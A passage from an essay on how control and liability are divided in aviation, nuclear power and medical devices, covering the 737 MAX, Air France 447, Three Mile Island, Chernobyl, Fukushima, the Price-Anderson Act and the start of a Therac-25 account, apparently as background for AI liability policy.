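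The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a new crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. Thirteen minutes after takeoff, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order airlines must obey to keep flying the aircraft. It required pilots to follow a procedure, using the same two switches, if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it did not mention MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the software a few days later. In December the FAA estimated in an analysis that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software.

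On 10 March 2019 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated four times. The pilots used the two switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, as the directive instructed. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel almost impossible to turn. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths in the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

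The airlines and crews also made mistakes. The Lion Air mechanic offered photographs of a different aircraft as proof of his repair. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that three of the four pilots had each flown more than 4,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience is a poor explanation for both accidents.

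### Engineering errors and separated duties

Only some of the failures behind the MAX crashes involved a separation between control and accountability, while others were mistakes by people who controlled the risk.

| Failure | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Engineering error | Boeing chose the design and could have used both sensors |
| Boeing expected a response in four seconds | Engineering error | Boeing could have tested this with ordinary airline crews |
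| The manual did not describe MCAS | Separation | Captains answered for their flights without information that Boeing had |
| The FAA approved MCAS without understanding it | Separation | The FAA had a duty to judge the design but lacked information and specialists |
| A repair firm calibrated a sensor wrongly, and a captain left the switches out of the log | Errors in maintenance and reporting | Each had control over the work in question |
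| The FAA let the MAX fly after the first crash | Error of judgement, with some separation | The FAA had the power and a forecast of more crashes, but victims could not sue it |

Relying on a single sensor was the clearest engineering error. Boeing had full control over that choice and much to lose if it was wrong. The crashes and the grounding eventually cost the company more than $20 billion. But the prospect of such a loss encourages precautions only if the people making the decision recognise the danger, and Boeing's engineers had classified it as modest.

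The assumption about pilots' reaction time was an engineering error, but it also further separated control from responsibility by making the pilots a backup for a faulty sensor. Boeing then left MCAS out of the manual, withholding information that would have helped them do this job. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, one person who recognised what to do was enough to save the aircraft, which suggests how much difference that information could have made.

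Airlines knew about MCAS by the time the Ethiopian flight crashed in March 2019. The pilots tried the official procedure but lacked the time and physical strength to make it work at that speed. A manufacturer or regulator that responds to a design fault with a warning may therefore pass responsibility for the risk to pilots without giving them the means to control it. Boeing's redesigned software compares the readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, so it depends much less on a quick response from the crew.

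### Who answered for the 737 MAX

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decided on pilot training. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms of a settlement worth just over $2.5 billion. Airlines received $1.77 billion of this and the victims' families received $500 million. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

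The charge concerned what Boeing had told the regulator, not the decision to rely on one sensor. The settlement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors tried only one person, Forkner, who advised on manuals and training and had not designed MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. No senior manager faced criminal charges, although Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety.

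The case against the company went on for almost five years. In January 2024 a panel blew off the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms in December 2024. The department and Boeing then agreed that Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families, and would not face prosecution. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed for public safety, but that he had no legal power to refuse.

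Boeing made a more direct admission in the civil cases brought by the Ethiopian victims' families. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensating them and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline. In return, the families gave up their claim to punitive damages, the extra sums that American juries can award to punish a defendant. Most of the cases ended in private settlements. The first verdict came in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

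Boeing has therefore paid heavily, and it failed to leave the loss with the airlines or crews. But a settlement gives outsiders little chance to question a company about what it did. The fullest explanations came from accident investigators and Congress, and neither could convict anyone or award compensation.

### What Boeing can certify in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions deal directly with the failures of information in the MAX case:

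- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features.
- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf.
- Managers face penalties if they interfere with those employees.

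The Act also set up a panel of experts to examine how manufacturers were using their delegated authority. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against employees who raised concerns.

Boeing kept some of its delegated authority throughout. The FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency. Inspectors found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, so the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. In May 2025 the agency had already renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. FAA inspectors continue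 to audit production and monitor Boeing's safety culture.

The comparison between alternate weeks is reasonable evidence about how well Boeing builds aircraft. It has little bearing on a case like MCAS, where the problem was in the approved design and the aircraft that crashed had been built to it.

The FAA (2026) certified a smaller version, the MAX-7, on 3 August after almost a decade of review. It states that its own staff carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It also required changes to flight-control software and the alerting system to meet the 2020 Act and the recommendations of accident investigators. Boeing can again certify that each aircraft matches its design, but the FAA is more closely involved in deciding whether a new design is safe.

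### Air France 447

Software counteracted the pilots' inputs on the 737 MAX, whereas on Air France flight 447 the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board when it entered a storm over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, which measure airspeed.

Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off. The flight computers also stopped providing the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. The captain was on his rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system treated the readings as invalid. When a pilot correctly but briefly lowered the nose, the warning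 started again. The aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the probes iced up.

French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew had pushed the aircraft into a stall after mishandling the loss of speed readings, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026). Prosecutors looked at what Airbus and Air France had done before the flight. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023.

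According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the 2023 court found that the companies had been negligent and held them liable under civil law, but it saw no certain causal link between the negligence and the crash, which a criminal conviction required. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at that trial but then appealed. The second trial ran from September to November 2025.

On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's appeal court, convicted both companies and gave each the maximum fine of €225,000. In a summary of its reasoning, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court listed four faults by Airbus:

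- Its cockpit display did not tell the crew in the first seconds that the speed probes were the source of the trouble.
- It had not introduced a suitable procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident.
- It rated the failure of the probes as "major" when it should have rated it as "hazardous".
- It delayed in telling airlines what it knew about earlier incidents.

The court found that Air France had not trained its crews for such a failure and had made poor use of reports from pilots whose probes had iced up in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths.

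The two courts differed mainly over how to treat the pilots' mistakes. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the first court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. She accepted that the pilots might have made errors, but said that "nothing can be held against them" because they had done as much as their abilities allowed. Her court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible".

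For the crew, this was a case of control being separated from responsibility. The pilots had to deal with a failure that they had not trained for and whose cause the display did not identify. Airbus and Air France had received reports of similar incidents and had the staff and authority to act on them. The stall warning that stopped at low speed was closer to an engineering fault. Stopping it was a sensible way to discard unreliable data, but it misled people exactly when they needed the warning.

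The conviction may still be overturned. Airbus, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and emphasised that the judgment contradicted the decisions of 2019 and 2023. Air France has also appealed, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris* (2026). The appeal will concern points of law, so the judges will not hear the evidence about the cockpit again.

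The fines are less than €1,000 per victim from each company, and CNA compares them to a few minutes of revenue. No airline or manufacturer would change its training budget to avoid a penalty of that size. Its effect depends on reputation, civil compensation and the formal recognition that families had sought for 17 years. In September 2026 a Paris court fined another airline, Spain's Swiftair, the same sum of €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. All 116 people on board had died in the 2014 crash of an aircraft that Swiftair owned and that was flying for Air Algérie.

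In both of these cases the companies ended up answering for the crashes, at least for now, although Elish and Hwang's history would suggest that courts keep blaming the pilots. Shifting the blame to the companies took years. After the first crash, Boeing publicly defended the MAX and drew attention to the crews' actions, and Airbus was still blaming the crew of flight 447 at the trial in 2025.

### Why flying is still so safe

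These accidents are exceptions in an industry with a strong safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, written after both MAX crashes, put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At the time, US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. Then, in January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Worldwide, the airlines' trade association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

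Aviation's low accident rate is evidence against the claim that dividing control among several companies necessarily leads to disaster. Most of these aircraft went through delegated certification, and on every flight a captain took responsibility for equipment that somebody else had designed. The accident rate alone does not show which part of the system made flying safer, since engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control have also improved. But aviation has rules that require people with information to pass it to those who have a duty to act, and there is good reason to think these rules help.

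Airlines must report serious technical failures to the regulator, and manufacturers must report dangerous defects, usually within 24 hours of identifying them. The regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, which legally obliges every operator of the affected model to change a part, a procedure or a manual. Airlines can therefore correct a fault they haven't discovered themselves, because a crew in another country noticed it.

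The weak point is how the problem is first described. For MCAS, Boeing's "major" classification allowed a design with one sensor. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA put a directive in force within nine days, but it covered only the symptoms and not the software that caused them. In the Air France case, the manufacturer also rated a failure as "major". The Paris court found that this rating had deprived the European regulator of the basis for a directive on procedures and training, and had prevented the aircraft from being grounded.

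Air France's pilots had reported the icing incidents, so the reporting step had worked. MercoPress's *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026) records that airlines improved their training and replaced the speed sensors on similar aircraft after the crash. The European regulator required the sensors to be replaced three months after the crash.

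## What happened in nuclear power?

Nuclear power divides control much as aviation does. A supplier designs the reactor, an electricity company operates it under a licence, and a regulator approves the design and inspects the plant. After an air crash, victims can sue the airline, the manufacturer or both, but in most countries with nuclear power, the law makes the operator pay for a nuclear accident, whoever caused it. This rule, called the channelling of liability, deliberately separates liability from control when the supplier's design caused the accident.

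Of the three best-known accidents, only Fukushima fell under a strict law of that kind. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are still useful comparisons because in both, the designers knew about a danger that the control room operators did not understand.

### Three Mile Island

Metropolitan Edison, a local electricity company, ran the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox designed the reactors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed them.

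At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, some of the pumps that helped cool the Unit 2 reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open, so it went out when the signal ended, whether or not the valve had closed. Engineers had added the light a year earlier, after the same valve failed during testing.

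The water gauge also misled the operators. They couldn't directly measure how much water covered the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. With the valve at the top of this tank open, water surged into it while the reactor was running dry. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically. About half the fuel melted. At 6.22 a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift suspected the valve and had a backup valve closed, much as a third pilot had worked out the solution on the flight before the Lion Air crash. Very little radiation escaped, and people living nearby received less on average than they would from a chest X-ray.

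The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The operators therefore had the power to keep it minor. But the Commission also found that the plant's written procedures for a loss of cooling water were inadequate and could lead operators into mistakes. Managers and engineers also struggled to work out what was happening and took a long time to recognise the damage to the fuel. Their confusion supports Elish's view of the control-room staff as a moral crumple zone.

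### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too, the level in the pressuriser rose and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel survived.

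Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the incident. In February 1978 a senior engineer at the company warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions on when they could safely turn off the pumps, and that the same events at full power might well have damaged the fuel. His warning got lost between two departments, and no new instructions reached customers before the accident. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors. Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers about these failures or emphasized them in its training courses.

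The NRC handled warnings no better. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year, and two of the agency's commissioners heard him only six days before the accident. The President's Commission found that the company and the regulator had disregarded several earlier warnings of this kind.

Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, had the information, staff and authority to correct its instructions, which would have taken a few days' work. The precaution was plainly worth taking under Learned Hand's test. The operators at Three Mile Island could have closed the backup valve at any moment, but nobody had told them what the company's engineers had learned. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded in 1980 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than equipment.

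The operator bore most of the cost. The NRC fined Metropolitan Edison $155,000, the most it could impose, and the company's owners lost an almost new reactor and had to clean it up, which cost about $1 billion. They sued Babcock & Wilcox for $4 billion but settled during the trial for $37 million in rebates on future services. The NRC fined Babcock & Wilcox $100,000 for failing to report what it knew.

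The utility also demanded $4 billion from the NRC, arguing that the loss would not have happened if the agency had told it about Davis-Besse. According to *TMI Lessons*, Devanney's critical account of nuclear regulation, the utility had to file the claim first with the NRC itself, which rejected it. A federal appeals court then dismissed the case in 1984 under the same immunity that protects the FAA when it certifies an aircraft carelessly.

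### New rules on reporting and training

After the accident, the NRC set up an office to look for patterns in incidents across all American plants. The NRC now requires operators to telephone it about serious events within hours and to send a written report within 60 days. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It collects incident reports from every plant, shares the lessons with the others, and sends teams to inspect how each plant is run. The companies had a financial reason to cooperate, because American law makes all of them share the cost of a large accident at any one plant.

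The NRC also required an instrument that shows the position of the relief valve itself. Operators began to train on simulators that copied their own control room, and an engineer joined each shift to advise them. New emergency procedures told operators how to respond to symptoms such as falling pressure, so they did not have to diagnose the fault first. This gave them more control over an accident, because they could protect the fuel even if they had misunderstood the cause. The approach suits a reactor better than an aircraft, because a reactor crew often has hours to act rather than seconds.

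A reporting system still depends on people acting on the reports. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Plants had received warnings about such leaks for years. NRC staff had wanted the reactor inspected by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner wait until February.

### Chernobyl and the two INSAG reports

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. The test ended in an explosion that destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months.

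The Soviet chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign specialists in Vienna that August. INSAG, a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based its first report, INSAG-1, on his account. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov and INSAG-1 acknowledged weaknesses in the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, but held that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned them into a disaster.

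INSAG revised this judgement in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, after seeing new Soviet studies of the physics. The IAEA describes the revision as a shift of emphasis from the staff's actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. INSAG also criticised how the whole Soviet nuclear industry managed and regulated safety, but it stood by the general conclusions of its first report.

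Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Inserting all the rods at once is the emergency shutdown procedure. In an RBMK reactor, a length of graphite hung beneath the absorbing part of each rod. The graphite was there to keep water out of the channel when the rod was raised. Because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, this helped the reactor use its fuel efficiently.

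But the graphite was shorter than the core. When an operator raised a rod completely, the graphite hung in the middle of its channel, with just over a metre of water below it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel before the absorbing part arrived, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up for the first few seconds. The rods took almost 20 seconds to go in fully.

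The effect was dangerous only if operators had raised nearly all the rods and then dropped them together. Plant rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core at all times. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts the figure shortly before the explosion at eight, based on later calculations, and says the operators may not have known they were below the limit. The control panel did not display the figure continuously, and the plant's computer took several minutes to calculate it.

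At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later, alarms signaled a rapid rise in power. Specialists have disagreed about whether the control rods started this surge. Nuclear Engineering International also describes another view, that the slowing pumps let water boil at the bottom of the core. Boiling also speeds up the reaction in an RBMK, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. Under either explanation, the emergency shutdown system did not work when the operators needed it.

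The designers knew more about this danger than the staff did. Soviet authorities had introduced the 15-rod limit after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. According to an account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought it was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread through the core. Their instructions did not explain that below the limit, an emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the effect in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants that he intended to restrict how far they could withdraw the rods, but he never did. Evidently people in the industry thought the dangerous conditions would not arise.

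INSAG-7 also dropped some of the accusations against the staff. For example, the first report had treated running the reactor at very low power as a violation, but no rule at the time prohibited it.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, went further in his reply to INSAG, published in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that if a reactor can explode in conditions that its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its use. Dyatlov was defending himself, and his argument leaves out the fact that he could have abandoned the test when the reactor's power fell far below the planned level. The crew had some control over that risk, but they would have had a much stronger reason to respect the 15-rod limit if someone had told them what it was for.

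In July 1987 a Soviet court convicted six people. The plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov each received ten years in a labour camp. A shift manager, the head of the reactor workshop and a state inspector based at the plant received between two and five years. The Politburo had dismissed a deputy director of the design institute and several senior officials in 1986, but no designer stood trial.

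Engineers later gave the surviving RBMKs longer absorbing sections and faster emergency shutdown. The designers could have made these changes when the Ignalina tests revealed the problem. The earlier explanation has still persisted, partly because influential bodies such as the NRC had finished their analyses before INSAG published its revision.

### Fukushima and the regulator's independence

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant and had bought its reactors from General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami then flooded the generators and electrical equipment that the cooling systems depended on, and three reactors melted down. At one point the accident had displaced more than 160,000 people.

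Japan's 1961 compensation law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident without proof of fault and without an upper limit. It exempts everyone else, including the companies that supplied the reactor. About 3,800 people challenged this exemption by suing the three suppliers over the design. A Tokyo court dismissed their case in 2016, and the Supreme Court ended it in 2019. American judges also dismissed a claim against General Electric, reasoning that Japan's compensation system offered an adequate alternative.

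The main risk, however, was a tsunami, and TEPCO was much better placed than its suppliers to assess how high one could be. In 2008 its engineers used a government study of earthquakes to calculate that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could strike the site, where the reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's executives commissioned further research and put off building defences. The company did not give the regulator the figure until four days before the accident.

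Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said the regulators' independence from the operators and from the ministries that promoted nuclear power was a mockery. The main safety agency was part of the trade ministry, which wanted more nuclear power, and it relied on TEPCO's expertise. The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all power. The government replaced the agency with a more independent one in September 2012.

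The courts have been much more lenient with the state. In March 2018 a district court in Tokyo held both the government and TEPCO liable to a group of evacuees. But in June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, in other cases, that the state was not liable. When the Tokyo High Court reconsidered the 2018 decision, it cleared the government of liability and halved the compensation. According to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*, the judge reasoned that a higher seawall based on the estimates of the time would not have kept the water out. One Supreme Court judge had dissented in 2022, arguing that the government could also have told TEPCO to make the buildings watertight.

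This reasoning does not contradict the commission, because a regulator can neglect its duty and still escape liability if a court finds that doing the job properly would have made no difference. But judges can reach that finding more easily if they consider only one precaution.

Later courts have followed the 2022 decision:

- In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group actions, leaving TEPCO liable and the government not, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.
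- On 2 September a court in Osaka awarded some of 221 evacuees about ¥90 million in total, against the ¥2.9 billion they had sought. It found that the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the government had used its powers over TEPCO, as 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.
- On 16 October the Sendai High Court cleared the state and refused to order the decontamination of Tsushima, a district where 98% of the land is still in the most heavily restricted zone. The residents plan to appeal, according to the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, in しんぶん赤旗's *故郷きれいにして返せ/津島原発訴訟原告団が東京集会/岩渕・山添氏が連帯* (2026).
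- On 28 October a Tokyo court ordered TEPCO to pay ¥63 million to 212 people, an average of about ¥300,000 each. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *일본 법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마 원전 피해 주민 212명에 5억 원 배상* reports that it rejected the claim against the state because the government had placed a duty on TEPCO to guard against tsunamis.

TEPCO's former executives have also escaped liability so far. Prosecutors twice declined to charge them before a panel of citizens forced a trial over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. It was the only criminal trial to come out of the accident, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former vice-presidents. Newsday reports that the court concluded nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had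 died the previous year. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, a court ordered four executives in 2022 to pay the company ¥13 trillion, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025.

The company therefore has to pay whether or not it was at fault, while the people who ran it, the regulator and the suppliers do not. TEPCO could not have paid alone. It has used money advanced by the state to pay more than ¥11 trillion in compensation, roughly a hundred times the ¥120 billion of insurance the law required. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in November 2026 that the state will recover this money in financial year 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

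### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The United States reaches a similar result to Japan's by a different route, with private money and an upper limit. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which some writers want to copy for AI, in 1957. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the Act encouraged private companies to invest in nuclear power by capping what an accident could cost them. Money for the victims comes from successive layers:

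| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The plant's private insurer | The first $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of every large reactor in the country, in equal shares | Up to $158.0 million per reactor, or about $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Nobody is obliged to pay, and Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

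The insurance covers a whole site, even if it has several reactors. In January 2024, the NRC raised the requirement from $450 million. The pool contains no money until an accident happens, when each owner receives a bill. The US Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025) calls this bill a "retrospective premium" and counted 95 reactors in the scheme.

Suppose an accident causes $2 billion of damage to people and property outside the plant. The insurer pays $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors split the other $1.5 billion, so each owes about $15.8 million per reactor, even if it had no part in the accident. In a large enough accident, owners would reach the limit of $158 million per reactor. They pay in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so the pool could take more than six years to fill.

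With the surcharge, the total is about $16.3 billion, which is consistent with the NRC's figure of more than $16 billion. The total changes with the number of reactors and an inflation adjustment every five years. Congress has promised to consider further help if claims exceed the limit, but has not promised any particular amount. In 2024 it extended the Act until the end of 2065.

The Act does not stop victims from suing a reactor's designer. But the operator's insurance and the pool cover anyone who may be legally liable for the accident, so they would pay any damages a court awarded against the designer. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Countries like Japan use legal channelling instead, which means victims can claim only against the operator. An American designer's ordinary liability insurance would not cover a nuclear accident, but it doesn't need to, because the operator's insurance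 and the pool already cover the designer. ANI, the insurer of American plants, writes that its policy fits together with the nuclear exclusion in other policies.

If an accident is serious enough, the Act also makes operators give up the defence that they were not careless. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not meet that threshold.

### Does channelling make designers careless?

The case against channelling follows from the economics of the lock. A designer that will never pay for harm to the public has less reason to prevent it, unless the operator bargains for a safer design. Electricity companies are well placed to bargain, because they spend billions on a reactor, employ nuclear engineers and can ask to see the drawings. But Metropolitan Edison could not have asked about the incident at Davis-Besse if it didn't know the incident mattered.

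The behaviour of Babcock & Wilcox is only weak evidence that channelling was to blame. The Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public, and at Three Mile Island insurers paid only about $71 million for such claims and the legal costs. The plant's owners lost more than ten times as much, and the Act did not prevent them from suing Babcock & Wilcox, the designer, for those losses. Babcock & Wilcox therefore still had a lot to lose from an accident, but it failed to pass on the warning anyway. The prospect of a large loss did not prevent the failures at Boeing either.

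Chernobyl cannot be blamed on channelling either. The Soviet state owned the plant and the design institute and controlled the regulator, so private lawsuits gave designers no reason for caution. The RBMK reactor does show how long a known defect can go uncorrected when its designers expect no consequences. At Fukushima, channelling put the cost on TEPCO, which had calculated the height of the tsunami and could have acted on it. General Electric's original layout put emergency generators in basements, but TEPCO had 40 years to move them.

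Defenders of channelling reply that it guarantees payment. Residents of Fukushima did not have to establish whether General Electric, TEPCO or a subcontractor was at fault, and a dispute among the companies could have delayed their compensation by years. But the guarantee depends on having enough money to pay the claims. At 150 yen to the dollar, TEPCO has paid more than $70 billion in compensation, over four times what the American scheme would provide. In Japan the state covered the shortfall. After an American accident of that size, victims would depend on Congress to vote for the rest of the money.

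The other reply is that designers don't need to face lawsuits because licensing already disciplines them. A regulator can refuse to approve a design, order changes to it and fine a supplier that conceals a defect. In principle, this works better than liability for very rare accidents, because it acts before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on how much money the designer has. The record is less encouraging. The NRC knew about Davis-Besse, the Soviet authorities allowed the RBMK to keep running after the Ignalina tests, and Japan's safety agency belonged to a ministry that was promoting the industry. Licensing can replace a designer's liability only if the regulator is competent and independent. If the regulator fails, the American and Japanese rulings suggest that victims probably won't be able to get compensation from it.

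The effect of channelling on reactor design is hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare and almost every country with a large nuclear industry uses some form of channelling. India tried an alternative in a 2010 law that still made operators compensate victims first, but let them recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. In principle, this kept the guarantee of payment and restored some of the designers' incentive to make reactors safer. But General Electric and Westinghouse were unwilling to build reactors in India on those terms, and in December 2025 India's parliament passed a new law that dropped the provision. India's experience shows that suppliers will stay away from a market to avoid this kind of liability, but since the American companies never built reactors under the 2010 law, we can't tell whether it would have made their reactors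 safer.

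## What happened with medical devices?

Medical devices are a closer parallel to access restrictions on AI than aircraft or reactors are, because many contain locks meant to stop users from doing something dangerous. Patients died in three cases after such locks were replaced or bypassed. In the 1980s a Canadian manufacturer replaced the physical locks on a radiotherapy machine with software. In 2000 physicists in Panama found a way round a limit in the software that planned their patients' radiation treatment. In 2017 a nurse in Tennessee overrode the restrictions on a drug cabinet, as she said her colleagues did every day.

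### Therac-25: replacing locks with software

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in late 1982. It could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam, or deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

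An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks, mechanical and electrical devices that stopped the beam from turning on in a dangerous state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

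*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account and is based on lawsuits and regulators' files. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who treats safety as a matter of control and feedback, writes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so some facts about how AECL developed the software are still missing.

Operators ran the machine from outside the treatment room. If the software detected a serious fault, it suspended the treatment and the operator had to reset the machine. For faults it classed as minor, it only paused, and the operator could continue by pressing the "P" key, up to five times. The screen might show only "Malfunction 54", and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator later testified that most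 malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety, and that she had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

### Six overdoses and AECL's replies

Eleven hospitals in the United States and Canada installed a Therac-25. Leveson and Turner describe six known overdoses. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date and place | Injury | AECL's response |
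|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | A woman received an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 rads and lost a breast and the use of an arm | Engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
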